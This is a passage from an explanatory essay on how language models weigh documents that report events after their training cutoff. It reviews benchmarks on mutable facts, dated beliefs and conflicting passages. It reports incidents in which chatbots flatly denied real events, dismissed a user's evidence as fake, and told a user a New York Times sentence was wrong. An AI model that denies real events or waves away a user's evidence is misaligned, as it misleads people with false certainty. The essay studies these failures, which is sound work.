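In the earlier chief executive example, change became the most probable explanation after about five months, a point all three models have reached.

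### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

On November 17, 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the model the date, but it kept responding that the year was 2024. In an X post quoted by van Adrichem and colleagues, Karpathy wrote that it "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it". When he offered proof, the model responded that the images were fake and the search results engineered, according to VOI's *Gemini 3 Surprised Now 2025, This Is The Cause*. The model's search tool had been off. Once Karpathy turned it on, the model accepted the date and wrote of "a massive case of temporal shock", as BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* reports.

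Google (2026) gives Gemini 3 Pro a cutoff of January 2025, so about ten months had passed, but the model's answers implied that no time had. If no time has passed, nothing can have changed, and news of a new chief executive looks as suspicious as an obituary with an unexpected birth year. More evidence from Karpathy didn't help because it all came from the source the model was already treating as suspect. The search results may have changed the model's answers because they came from elsewhere.

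Search results did not always convince a model of the current date. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a post from early 2026, describes what one user found in the written reasoning of Gemini 3 Pro. Asked who leads the US Department of War, the model searched, found pages from 2026 and wrote that they strongly suggested "alternate reality or satire", but it still gave the right name. On another question, it treated the search results as simulated and took the date in its own input, February 12, 2026, as further evidence of a test. Asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, it considered whether the user wanted a forecast presented as news. The writer reports that the final answers were nearly always reasonable, though the model wasted a lot of reasoning. A handful of queries by one user can't show how common this is, but they show that a model can treat the correct date in its input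 as a reason to doubt that date.

Some suspicion of a date in a prompt is reasonable, since testers do use false ones. The Stanford researchers, for example, told models that it was 2223. But developers keep models in service for a year or more, so when the date is within a year or two of the cutoff, the model is much more likely to be in ordinary use than in a test.

### When the input contains no date

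A model that isn't given the date can still estimate the year from when people use models. Only Anthropic and its testers could use Claude Fable 5.1 before its release, two months after its cutoff, and it will remain in service until at least 14 months after the cutoff. If people used it evenly over those twelve months, a third of the use would fall in 2026 and two thirds in 2027. Its best single guess at the current year is therefore 2027, not the year of its cutoff.

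The average elapsed time would be eight months. With a change rate of 0.12 a year, a chief executive in office at the cutoff has a 7.7 percent chance of having left by then. Averaging that chance over the range from two to 14 months gives 7.6 percent, so for slow-changing facts, using the average elapsed time works almost as well as using the full range.

Real use is not spread so evenly over time. Many people switch when a newer model appears, which shortens the typical gap, and Anthropic's *Models overview* already recommends Claude Fable 5.2 for the most demanding work. But the gap can be longer, because the retirement date is only the earliest possible one and a model that people can download has none. A model that relies on its own impression of its cutoff should also move that date later, because its training data contains little text from the final months.

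A supplied document can narrow the estimate. If the newest event in any document is from October 2026, the current date is October 2026 or later, unless the document is false or announces the event in advance. The model should rule out earlier dates but not assume that it is still October. The publication date is a less reliable guide, because websites change pages without changing their dates. Paleka and colleagues found a page dated January 14, 2024, that mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. Unfamiliar names are also evidence that time has passed. When Gemini 3 Pro found search results about "GPT-5.2", it treated the name as fictional in its reasoning, although new models appear every few months and unfamiliar names are to be expected a year after the training text ends.

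## Do language models register which facts can change?

Even if a model knows how much time has passed, it must treat facts that can change differently from fixed ones to weigh a contradicting document sensibly. Its training text doesn't label which facts are which.

Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024), in *MULAN*, looked for such a difference in six models with 7 billion weights each. They used 35 kinds of fact from Wikidata. Thirteen were mutable, such as a footballer's team. Twelve were fixed and had a single answer, such as a place of birth, and ten were fixed but had several answers at once, such as a country's neighbours. The last group served as a control because a footballer plays for several teams over a career and models see their training text in shuffled order, so a model might store those teams the same way it stores the neighbours of France.

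All six models did worst on mutable facts and were least confident about them. In Llama-2, the first token of the answer had an average probability of 0.55 for fixed facts with one answer, 0.41 for those with several, and 0.28 for mutable facts. The models' activations are better evidence that they register which facts can change, because low confidence might only mean that they knew the mutable facts less well. Fierro and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell mutable facts from fixed ones using a model's activations, and tested it on kinds of fact it had not seen in training. It was right 74 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 60 to 64 percent for a classifier that used only the wording of the questions.

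They also tested how easily a prompt could change a model's answer. The prompt began with "Imagine that", stated a false answer, and then asked for the fact. Llama-2 gave the new answer for 73 percent of mutable facts and 57 percent of fixed facts with one answer. Four of the other five models also changed their answers more often for mutable facts, but the original LLaMA did so less often (59 percent for mutable facts and 72 percent for fixed ones). The result for most models fits the theory that a belief deserves less protection if it may have expired. But the test measured whether models would suppose something, which requires no reason to believe it, rather than whether they would believe a report.

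### Does a document move mutable facts more easily?

In the same year, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) reported the opposite in *DYNAMICQA*, finding that a passage moved a model's answer less the more edits a fact had on Wikidata. They gave three 7-billion-weight models a Wikipedia passage with each question, sometimes after replacing the answer in the passage with a similar but false one. They counted a model as persuaded if it gave the passage's answer after giving a different one without the passage. The passages persuaded the models in 61 to 78 percent of cases for facts that Wikidata's editors had left alone, but in only 45 to 61 percent for facts that the editors had changed repeatedly.

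If mutable facts really are harder to move, models update less readily on the facts that are more likely to be out of date, which is the reverse of what they should do. Marjanović and colleagues suggest that a changing fact appears in the training text with several answers, which compete with the one in the passage. Their measurements support this only weakly. The variety of a model's answers without a passage should reflect such competition, but it had no correlation with how far the passage moved the model. The number of edits had a correlation of −0.27 with that movement.

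An edit count is also a poor measure of change. In *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*, Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026) point out that 1,369 of the 2,495 supposedly changing facts had a count of two, only one more than the static facts. Some were of a kind that never changes, such as who directed a film. Corrections and synonyms also count as edits, and Shrinivasan and Razniewski, who checked Wikidata changes by hand, found that few reflected a change in the world. Dey and colleagues also corrected an error in the scoring code and found that the models answered only 12 to 23 percent of the questions correctly without a passage. Most passages therefore didn't contradict a correct stored answer.

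Dey and colleagues then ran each study's method on the other's facts. With *DYNAMICQA*'s method and *MULAN*'s facts, mutable facts were still easier to change. Passages changed Llama 2 Chat's answer in 80 percent of cases for mutable facts and 70 percent for fixed facts that have a single answer. With *MULAN*'s method and *DYNAMICQA*'s facts, three of four models gave up "changing" facts less readily than static ones, and the fourth showed almost no difference. Which kind of fact was easier to change therefore depended mostly on the choice of facts. *MULAN*'s result deserves more weight because it sorts facts by kind, which is closer to real mutability than *DYNAMICQA*'s edit count.

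This may not hold for other models. In the Gemma 3 family, the model with 4 billion weights replaced mutable facts more readily than fixed ones (47 versus 38 percent), but the models with 1 billion and 12 billion weights showed almost no difference. Dey and colleagues consider it an open question whether a supplied text reliably resolves conflicts over facts that change.

### Asking about mutability, and reading it from the activations

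Researchers can also ask a model directly whether a fact can change. In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) collected questions that people had put to a chat assistant, had linguists label whether the answers could change, and asked twelve models for the same judgment in seven languages. Llama 3.1 70B reached a weighted F1 score of 0.875, and GPT-4.1, the only proprietary model of the twelve, reached 0.807. Guessing would give 0.637, and two versions of Phi-3 scored below that. A small classifier trained for the task did best, at 0.906.

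The models' uncertainty predicted mutability much less well than their stated judgments did. Its correlation with mutability was between 0.17 and 0.35, so a model can classify a company's chief executive as a fact that may change and still name one with full confidence.

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, tried to detect from a model's activations which facts had changed since its cutoff. They asked six models with up to 9 billion parameters about heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organisations and owners of companies in years after the cutoff. They then trained a linear classifier on the activations to separate facts that had changed from those that hadn't. On facts not seen in training, the classifier scored a changed fact higher than an unchanged one 80 to 93 percent of the time. Methods based on the model's confidence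 did so 49 to 56 percent of the time, which is close to chance.

A model can't have learned of events after its training text ended, so the classifier must be using information in the activations that predicts change. That information includes more than a fact's average rate of change. Elbadry and colleagues compared the classifier with a formula that assumed each fact changed at a constant rate, based on its own history. Where a history was available, the formula ranked changed facts above unchanged ones 71 percent of the time, and the classifier did so 91 percent of the time. Where no change was on record before the cutoff, the formula could do no better than chance, but the classifier still reached 78 percent. The additional information might be how long someone had already served or when a term was due to end, though the experiments don't identify it.

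The models seem to make little use of this information when they answer. They were generally less confident in outdated names than in correct ones, but they gave 31 percent of the outdated names with more confidence than the typical correct answer. An outside system could use the information to choose which answers to check. Using the classifier to choose a fifth of the answers for checking would have found 63 percent of the outdated ones, compared with 49 percent using the formula.

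### Do models attach dates to what they have learned?

Knowing that a fact can change is different from holding dated beliefs about it. In *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025) tested dated beliefs with TimeStress, a dataset of 2,003 well-known facts that were true for a limited period. For each fact, they compared the probability of the answer after a right date and after a wrong one. A model should assign a higher probability to "Barack Obama" after "In 2011, who was the president of the USA?" than after the same question about 1998. The dates were years, months or days, and each fact had on average 11 right dates and 74 wrong ones of each kind.

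The best five of the 18 open models, which had up to 70 billion weights, ranked the right date higher in 72 to 83 percent of comparisons, where chance would give 50. Averaged over all models, the probability of an answer was highest during the period when it was true and fell gradually before and after. The models had evidently learned roughly when each fact was true.

Even the most consistent model, Gemma 2 27B, got every comparison right for only 6 percent of the facts. This standard is strict, since those dates allow roughly 2,400 comparisons per fact. A model with an independent 99.9 percent chance of getting each comparison right would get them all right for only about 9 percent of facts.

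The size of the mistakes is more worrying than their number. Ammar Khodja and colleagues looked at facts for which a model ranked a right year above a wrong one in at least 95 percent of comparisons. Of the wrong years it still ranked above a right one, 9 percent were very far off: their distance from the middle of the period when the fact was true was at least three times the length of that period. For an eight-year presidency, that means an error of 24 years or more. Most mistakes were much closer, as one would expect from a blurred memory of the dates, but a person who knew when Obama was president wouldn't make the distant ones.

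Models were also inconsistent when the precision of the date changed. In 38 percent of cases where a model made no mistakes on a fact with one kind of date, such as years, it made at least one with another kind, such as months or days. For example, a model might correctly place a chief executive in 2025 but fail to place her in March 2025, although the second follows from the first if she held the post all year.

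Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, examined how a year in the prompt affects a model's answer. The correct completion of "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" is Real Madrid, but if the year is 2020, it is Juventus. They ran four models of 7 to 8 billion weights on such pairs of prompts and copied the activation at the end of the subject's name from one run into the other, for example from the 2010 run into the 2020 run. This raised the score of the answer for the year the activation came from, lowered the score of the answer for the other year, and barely changed the scores of the subject's other answers.

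The effect was mostly specific to the subject. When Niwa and colleagues instead added the average difference that the year made for other subjects, they got at most about a quarter of the effect. They also found a second route, in which the last position of the prompt takes up the year directly, and the models used both routes for most questions. The experiment included only facts for which a model already gave different correct answers for at least two separate years, so it can't show how common dated beliefs are. It does show that where a model has dated beliefs, it stores several answers side by side, and which one it gives depends on the year.

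### Two stored answers for one post

If a model has stored answers from different years, a question without a date may bring out the wrong one. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) call this parametric temporal conflict, in which the newer answer is in the weights but the model gives the older one a higher probability until the prompt contains a date. They collected 8,746 changes of office-holder between 2010 and 2024 from Wikidata, covering heads of state, heads of government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. Then they compared the probabilities that four base models, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, gave to the old and new names.

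When the question had no date, the models gave the older name a higher probability in 53 to 54 percent of all cases, so they had no general preference for the newer one. The newer name may not be the current holder's, since the post may have changed hands again. To separate conflict from ignorance, Hossain and colleagues kept only the cases where a model gave the newer name a reasonable probability once the question included a suitable date. That left 28 percent of cases for the smallest model and 66 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. Of these cases, 4.1 to 10.3 percent were conflicts.

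Conflict therefore explains only a minority of the outdated preferences. Llama-3.1-8B preferred the older name in roughly 4,700 cases, and 596 of them, about one in eight, met the definition of conflict. In the others, the newer name was too improbable even with a date, or the date didn't reverse the preference.

In cases of conflict, a short date prefix such as "In 2024:" produced the newer name 61 to 81 percent of the time. The method partly guarantees this result, because a case counted as a conflict only if a differently worded date had already reversed the preference. It is more informative to compare the prefix with an instruction to answer with the current, most up-to-date fact, which worked in only 15 to 42 percent of the same cases. The word "current" is little help if a model places the present too early or has no definite estimate of the date, whereas a year specifies which answer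 to select.

To find where in the network the choice is made, Hossain and colleagues copied the activation at the last token from the dated prompt into the undated one, one layer at a time. At the best layer, this switched the preference to the newer name in 72 to 85 percent of cases. The effective layers were in the upper part of every model. In Llama-3.1-8B the best layer was the last, where the activation almost determines the output, so for that model the result shows when the choice is complete but gives little evidence of how it is made.

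A second experiment shifted the activations in the direction that a date moves them on average. This produced the newer name in 29 to 62 percent of conflicts, compared with 18 to 31 percent for a random shift of the same size. The date therefore has a specific effect on the activations, although writing it in the prompt produced the newer name more often.

All these figures apply to conflicts that the researchers had already identified by checking both names. A classifier they trained to pick out conflicts from the undated question alone did little better than chance, and at its most permissive setting it caught between 3 and 23 percent of them. Elbadry and colleagues' classifier succeeded at predicting whether the world had changed, which is a different task from predicting whether the model had stored the newer name. A list of one model's conflicts wouldn't help identify another's either,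 since only six of the 1,287 conflicts found in at least one of the four models were common to all four.

### The same pattern in larger models

Four small base models are a narrow sample, and their free-form text often named nobody. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 deployed models on Vietnam's reduction of its 63 provinces to 34 on July 1, 2025. At least 20 of the models had learned of the reform. Yet when asked which province an old address was in, with no date given, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11 percent of their answers. Adding only a post-reform date to the question raised this share to as much as 100 percent.

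The position of the date also mattered. In a follow-up with 80 addresses, Phan and Nguyen put today's date in the system prompt and switched off written reasoning. Ten of twelve models still gave only the old province in 68 to 100 percent of their answers. When the models could reason and the date was in the question, seven of eight never gave only the old province. Van Adrichem and colleagues had likewise found that a model can repeat the date it has been given and still use verb tenses that don't fit that date.

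The test may exaggerate the problem. An address that names an abolished district hints that the question is about the old map, and a person might answer from that map too. But the result makes it unlikely that only small models store answers from different years.

### What the document contradicts

Suppose that B replaced A as chief executive in June 2025 and that the model's training text runs to January 2026. The model answers A when asked who runs the company, but B when asked who ran it in November 2025. Its dated beliefs, that A was in charge in March 2025 and B in November, are true and consistent, and only its undated answer is wrong.

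An October 2026 article that names B as chief executive contradicts the model's default answer but agrees with what it has stored. The model only needs to select the right one of its two answers. It has no false dated belief to revise, and it has nothing to update because the company has not changed its chief executive since the cutoff. Its knowledge is therefore neither simply wrong nor simply out of date. If it treats the article as news of a change after the cutoff, it will wrongly answer that A was still in charge in December 2025.

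If the article names C instead, the undated answer implies that C succeeded A, while the dated answer correctly implies that C succeeded B. So the probability that the model's belief was right at its cutoff depends on how the question is worded. Before comparing a document with its stored knowledge, a model would do better to work out who held the post at its cutoff date than who holds it now.

Having the newer answer in the weights may also help when documents disagree. Phan and Nguyen supplied an old and a new passage together and found that five models with the reform in their weights gave outdated answers in at most 5 percent of cases, compared with 14 to 30 percent for small models without it. The five also differed from the others in size or provider, which may explain part of the gap.

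## What do language models do when a document reports a changed world?

In experiments, language models mostly accept what a supplied document reports about recent events, whether or not it is true. In January 2026, however, two popular chatbots denied that real events had happened, and one kept denying them after a user pasted in a sentence from a newspaper.

### Invented news from before and after the cutoff

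*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) gave six models true and false news passages with 3,629 questions about dated events. All the models except Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 1,827 questions about events from January 2020 to April 2024, before those models' training cutoffs. All six answered the other 1,802, about events from November 2024 to April 2026, after their cutoffs. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote three passages of similar length in the style of a news report: one supporting the right answer, one supporting an invented answer, and one leaving the question open. Each model also answered its questions without a passage, to show what it already knew.

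The baseline prompt warned the model that the passage might be wrong and told it to give the answer it believed correct if the passage contradicted its own knowledge. The table shows how often each model, with this prompt, adopted the invented answer when the passage was false and gave the right answer when the passage was true.

| Model | False passage, before cutoff | False passage, after cutoff | True passage, before cutoff | True passage, after cutoff |
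|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 92.0% | 92.3% | 86.9% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 80.5% | 85.8% | 86.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82.1% | 94.1% | 84.2% | 86.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 88.8% | 82.9% | 82.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 93.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | 71.6% | – | 71.6% |

GPT-5.1 and o4-mini rejected most of the invented answers about events before the cutoff, but all six models adopted most of those about events after it. Five of the six took the invented answer from a false passage at least as often as they took the right answer from a true one.

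What a model already knew explains much of the difference. Without a passage, GPT-5.1 could answer 78 percent of the questions about earlier events. With a passage, it adopted the invented answer for 33 percent of the questions it could already answer and 76 percent of those it couldn't, still well below the 92 percent for later events. A model may know enough about a period to find an invented answer implausible even when it can't supply the right one. Lai and Huang also warn that the two sets of questions differ in topic and difficulty.

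Without a passage, the models answered only 1.3 to 10.0 percent of the later questions correctly. Most of these questions ask for details of new events, so the passage usually has no stored answer to contradict. Under postulate R2, a reader in this situation simply adds the news to her beliefs. High adoption rates for later events therefore show that models readily add beliefs, but not that they readily give up old ones. Adding them is not clearly a mistake, because a reader who knows nothing about an event should believe a single coherent report of it from a source that is usually right.

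For some later questions, the model does have an outdated answer stored, for example when somebody new has taken an office. The results don't show how many questions are like this, because Lai and Huang count both wrong answers and admissions of ignorance as not knowing. A few questions in the later set are about old facts. One, taken from an April 2026 news item, asks which office Justin Fairfax held in Virginia between 2018 and 2022.

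The earlier questions do produce conflicts, but not about changes in the world. In December 2020, Joe Biden chose Xavier Becerra as health secretary, and no later event can change that. A passage that names Julian Castro instead implies that the model was wrong all along. If a model accepts the passage, it revises its belief about what happened in December 2020. The benchmark tests revision on the earlier questions and mostly tests whether models add beliefs on the later ones, with few cases of update in either set.

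The passages also don't name a source, which a careful reader would want to know. When a passage left a later question open, the models often answered anyway. Claude 3.7 Sonnet abstained in 81 percent of these cases, but GPT-4.1-mini abstained in only 27 percent. GPT-4.1-mini could answer just 5 percent of the later questions on its own, so most of its answers in these cases were probably guesses.

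### What a request to check the passage changed

Lai and Huang also tried a prompt called Verify, which tells the model to check whether the passage is sufficient, consistent and trustworthy, and to abstain if it isn't. The model must base its answer primarily on the passage and may use its own knowledge only to detect obvious contradictions and unsupported claims. Given the false passage about Biden's health secretary, o4-mini answered "Becerra" under the baseline prompt and "Castro" under Verify.

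For events before the cutoff, Verify made all five models adopt more invented answers. The rate rose from 42.7 to 74.8 percent for GPT-5.1 and from 33.9 to 87.0 percent for o4-mini. GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages fell from 92.3 to 62.5 percent, almost entirely because it abstained more often. Under the baseline prompt, o4-mini answered 877 questions correctly with either passage, but under Verify it failed both ways on 195 of them, adopting the invented answer when given the false passage and abstaining when given the true one.

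This kind of check can find gaps and inconsistencies within a passage, but a coherent false report has none. The model must compare the passage with something else to detect the falsehood, and Verify gives the model's own knowledge a minor role in that comparison.

To separate the effects of the two instructions, Lai and Huang gave five models a prompt that gave the passage priority but didn't ask for a check, using 902 of the later questions. Adoption of invented answers rose to about 97 percent in every model. With Verify, it was 1.8 percentage points lower for o4-mini and 17.5 points lower for Llama 4 Maverick. This suggests that giving the passage priority increases adoption and asking for a check reduces it, although the prompts also differ in wording.

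Asking for an explanation did little to reveal the conflict. Lai and Huang picked 31 later questions that o4-mini had answered correctly without a passage and under the baseline prompt, but wrongly under Verify. They asked the model to write down what it knew, compare this with the passage and then answer. It still gave the invented answer to 27 of the questions, and its explanations mentioned neither its earlier answer nor a conflict.

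Another prompt, Adversarial-Aware, warned that the passage might be deliberately misleading and told the model to trust its own knowledge if the two disagreed. For events before the cutoff, all five models adopted fewer invented answers than under the baseline prompt, and their accuracy with true passages changed by less than one point. GPT-5.1 had replaced 552 correct answers with invented ones under Verify, and it got 546 of those right again under Adversarial-Aware.

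The warning seems to do almost no harm on this evidence, but the earlier questions don't reveal its main drawback because they are about dated events, for which a correct stored answer never goes out of date. If a model has learned that A is chief executive, in October 2026 it would read in the same prompt that a correct article about B is probably wrong. The later questions would rarely reveal this drawback either, because the models seldom had a stored answer.

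### Invented changes and conflicting documents

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ConflictBank*, compared reports of change with plain misinformation. They made false claims by swapping a wrong name or place into facts from Wikidata. For the reports of change, they also added a future period, as in the claim that Elon Musk is chief executive of Google in 2035. A language model then wrote a passage supporting each claim. They tested twelve models, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights, on questions that each model could answer correctly without a passage.

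When given only the contradicting passage, every model abandoned its stored answer more often than it kept it. The models did so slightly more often when the passage reported a change than when it contained misinformation. Llama 2 70B kept 7.8 percent of its stored answers after reports of change and 9.5 percent after misinformation.

A passage about 2035 gives no reason to change an answer about today, so a model that adopts the new name for an undated question has ignored the date. A greater readiness to accept change would be sensible if the reports concerned the present. In a further experiment, Su and colleagues supplied two passages, one for each answer, and made the questions more specific by adding a year where the passages reported a change and a description of the person where they concerned a namesake. Llama 3 70B then kept its stored answer 8 percent of the time instead of 68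 percent. Su and colleagues infer that detail makes models trust a document more. A simpler explanation is that the new answer is the right one for a question about 2035, and the model used the year to choose between the passages.

Models can also classify a passage as false and still rely on it. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?*, built similar passages and asked models whether each was misinformation. When the models knew the true fact, GPT-4o flagged 99 percent of the invented changes and 91 percent of the plain errors, and Llama 3 70B flagged 95 and 75 percent. But when the models answered a question with one such passage in the prompt, they kept their own correct answer less than 20 percent of the time.

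The high detection rates are weak evidence of skill because they count only false passages. A model that called everything misinformation would score 100 percent. The smallest Qwen2.5 model flagged 93 percent of the invented changes and the largest 77 percent, which suggests that some models use the label more freely. A future date is also a strong clue that a passage is invented, and a hoax about a recent appointment wouldn't contain one.

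Yang and colleagues (2026) studied conflicts between supplied documents, not between a document and stored knowledge. In a temporal conflict, each statement is true for its own time. In one example, a passage places a researcher at Cleveland State University in the early 2000s, and another, dated December 2038, reports that he has completed 14 years at Macquarie University. To answer where he was in 2030, a model has to work out that he had been at Macquarie since 2024.

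Yang and colleagues tested seven models on 5,781 examples of six types of conflict. The table gives the accuracy for the three types that have a single right answer. In the third of these, inferential conflict, a reader can find the contradiction only by reasoning from several statements.

| Model | Temporal | Misinformation | Inferential |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 61.5% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.7% | 38.6% | 42.4% |
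| GPT-OSS-120B | 64.5% | 51.4% | 44.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.9% | 54.6% | 44.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.7% | 46.0% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5% | 27.5% | 24.8% |

All but the smallest model did better on temporal conflicts than on misinformation. A model can settle a temporal conflict using only the dates in the documents, but it needs outside knowledge or a judgment about plausibility to decide which of two scientific findings is invented. Even so, GPT-5 got about a third of the temporal questions wrong.

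The order of the documents can also affect the answer. In Su and colleagues' experiments, Llama 2 70B kept its stored answer only 39 percent of the time when the contradicting passage came last, closest to the question. When Yang and colleagues asked for a balanced summary, the first document had the most influence on all seven models.

### Denials of real events

Without a document, a model can judge a claim about a recent event only by its stored knowledge. In *RealFactBench*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) had seven models classify claims as true, false or unknown. GPT-4o's F1 score was 70 percent for claims from before 2024 but 49 percent for the most recent ones, where its verdicts were no better than guesses. It answered "unknown" for 29 percent of the recent claims, up from 8 percent, but still gave a verdict on most of them. When the researchers gave it a web search tool and retested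 it on the claims it had got wrong, it corrected 53 percent of them.

On January 3, 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, the magazine *WIRED* asked several chatbots about the raid. ChatGPT responded "That didn't happen", according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web. So Why Don't They?*. Perplexity, an AI search service, responded that Maduro was still president as of late 2025 and that any contrary claims probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios, as quoted in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. Claude and Google's chatbot got the news right, according to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*.

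In these cases, the user supplied no document, only a question that assumed the raid had happened. *WIRED* described the denials as expected behaviour because the version of ChatGPT it used had a training cutoff of September 2024. Columbia Journalism Review objects that the cutoff would have made the answers outdated every time, and the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, found that they were not always outdated. The answers may have depended on whether the chatbot ran a search.

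A training cutoff can explain why a model doesn't know about an event, but it doesn't justify denying that the event happened. Training text that ends in September 2024 wouldn't mention a raid in January 2026 even if the raid took place, so the lack of any mention isn't evidence against it. Such raids are very rare, so a model has good reason to doubt a user who reports one without evidence. That doubt justifies running a search or saying it doesn't know, but not telling the user that nothing happened.

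Three days later, ChatGPT rejected a document as well. Earp (2026), in *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?*, describes asking ChatGPT 5.2 why María Corina Machado, the Venezuelan opposition leader, had received the prize. She had won it the previous October, but ChatGPT responded that she had not, and that people often confuse it with the Sakharov Prize, a European Parliament award she received in 2024. ChatGPT had only Earp's claim to go on until Earp pasted in a sentence from the previous day's *New York Times* that mentioned her Nobel Peace Prize. ChatGPT responded that the newspaper was wrong, might have mixed up the two prizes, and should correct the error.

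ChatGPT treated the report as false, which is one of the three explanations for a contradiction. Machado's real Sakharov Prize made a mix-up plausible, and a model can't check whether a pasted sentence comes from a newspaper. But the Nobel committee awards a peace prize in most years, so the belief that somebody has never won it can go out of date every October. If the model's training text ended before the 2025 award, what it learned about earlier winners could not rule out a win by Machado that year. In that case, a new award was far more likely than a mistake by a major newspaper about one of the world's best-known prizes. A model that answers as if no time has passed since its training, as Gemini 3 did, will miss that explanation.

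### The trade-off between credulity and denial

The experiments and the incidents differ in ways that may explain their opposite results. Lai and Huang supplied whole passages and asked for a bare answer, usually about an event for which the model had no stored answer. Earp supplied one sentence, after ChatGPT had given a firm answer on the subject in the same conversation. People are also more likely to write about a chatbot's denial than about a correct answer, so the incidents don't show how common denials are.

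The two failures are connected, however. For events after the cutoff, stored knowledge does little to separate true reports from false ones, so a model that becomes more suspicious tends to reject both. Verify had this effect on three of the six models:

| Model | Invented answers adopted | Correct answers with true passages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.6% → 60.9% | 71.6% → 56.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.8% → 76.9% | 82.0% → 62.5% |
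| DeepSeek-V3 | 93.4% → 89.0% | 82.7% → 63.4% |

In each case, accuracy with true passages fell further than the adoption of invented answers. The tradeoff is even worse if most documents are true. If 95 percent are, as in the earlier calculations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would lose about 148 correct answers and avoid about 5 invented ones for every 1,000 documents. That would be worthwhile only if believing a false report did nearly 28 times as much harm as missing a true one, which might hold for a message about new bank details but is unlikely to hold for the name of a chief executive.

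The Adversarial-Aware prompt caused a smaller loss of accuracy. On 902 later questions, o4-mini adopted invented answers 7.1 points less often than under the baseline prompt, and its accuracy with true passages fell by 2.5 points. On the same assumption, it would lose about 24 correct answers per 1,000 documents and avoid about 4 invented ones. The loss would probably be larger for questions on which the model has an outdated answer, since the prompt instructs it to trust that answer.

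How much a model should doubt a document that contradicts its beliefs depends on the kind of fact and the time since the model's cutoff. Under the assumptions used earlier, a document that contradicts a model's belief about a chief executive is probably false one month after the cutoff but probably true two years after it. To judge this, the model needs a usable sense of the date and of which facts can change.

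To make fewer errors of both kinds at once, a model needs evidence that separates true reports from false ones, such as the date of the event or a second, independent report. But models are biased in how they use a second document. When Su and colleagues supplied one passage that agreed with the stored answer and one that contradicted it, the models kept the stored answer more than half the time. This tendency protects them against a hoax, but after a real change, a search will still return many older pages that name A, and models will tend to favour those pages over the October article about B.

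### The earlier-date test

These acceptance rates don't show whether a model has revised a belief, updated one or merely copied a name from the document, because its answer about the present is the same in all three cases. Asking the model about an earlier date, after it has read the document, can distinguish them.

A suitable test would begin with companies for which a model, without any document, correctly names A as the chief executive in March 2025. The model would then read one of two articles, neither of which mentions A. One reports that B took over in July 2026, and the other, which would have to be invented, reports that B has been in charge since 2024. In separate conversations, each containing only the article and one question, the model would answer who runs the company now and who ran it in March 2025.

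| Answer for now | Answer for March 2025 | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | The model rejected the report |
| B | A | The model updated its belief |
| B | B | The model revised its belief, or copied the name |

If the model accepts the report, the second row is right for the July article and the third row for the article that goes back to 2024. A model that gives the same pair of answers for both articles isn't using the date of the appointment. Asking who ran the company in 1995, when somebody else did, would distinguish revision from copying. Neither article gives any reason to answer B, so a model that does is probably repeating the only name it has just read.

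The articles must leave out A's name because a model could otherwise copy the earlier answer from the text. An article that gives no date for the appointment would also test whether the model treats an unexplained contradiction as a change or as its own mistake. The experimenter could then vary today's date in the prompt. The later that date is, the more often a sensible reader should keep A as the answer for March 2025.

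Yin and colleagues, among others, already use such questions to judge model editing. *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict* comes close to the test for documents in the input. For example, it asks which team LeBron James played for in 2014 and supplies his Wikipedia page from either soon after that year or the latest year in the collection.

When given the latest page, the three models tested no longer correctly answered 22 to 24 percent of the earlier-year questions they had got right without a page. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, lost 24 percent, but the page also helped it with questions it had got wrong, so its overall accuracy rose from 62 percent to about 71 percent.

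The models may have lost correct answers because they overwrote the past with the present, but the results don't show how many of the wrong answers named a later team. Even with the page from soon after the year in question, the models lost 15 to 20 percent of their correct answers, so part of the loss probably comes from the difficulty of finding a fact in a long text. When Llama 3.1 70B received only the most relevant excerpts from the latest page, it lost 10 percent. The correct answers are also hard to interpret. A later Wikipedia page usually still mentions the earlier teams, so a model can answer correctly by reading the page, whether or not it has kept its own belief about 2014.

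Yang and colleagues' temporal questions have the same limitation. They are about a year before, between or after the dates in the documents, but the documents supply the competing answers. They test whether a model can put dated reports in order, which it must be able to do before it can update correctly. The experimenter has to ask about a period the document leaves out to find out whether the document has changed what the model believes about the past.

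## What should a model keep, drop and say once it accepts the report?

The earlier-date test covers only one belief, but a change of chief executive affects many others. Suppose a model with a January 2026 cutoff has accepted an October article that names B as chief executive. The table compares an article in which B took over from A in July 2026 with one in which B has been in charge since 2024.

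| The model believed that | B took over in July 2026 | B has been in charge since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A ran the company in March 2025 | Keep | Drop |
| A approved the accounts that spring | Keep | Drop |
| A is the person to write to | Drop | Drop |
| D is the deputy chief executive | Less certain | Less certain |
| The company will open shops in Spain | Less certain | Keep, as B's plan |
| The company is in talks to buy a rival | Less certain | Keep, as B's talks |

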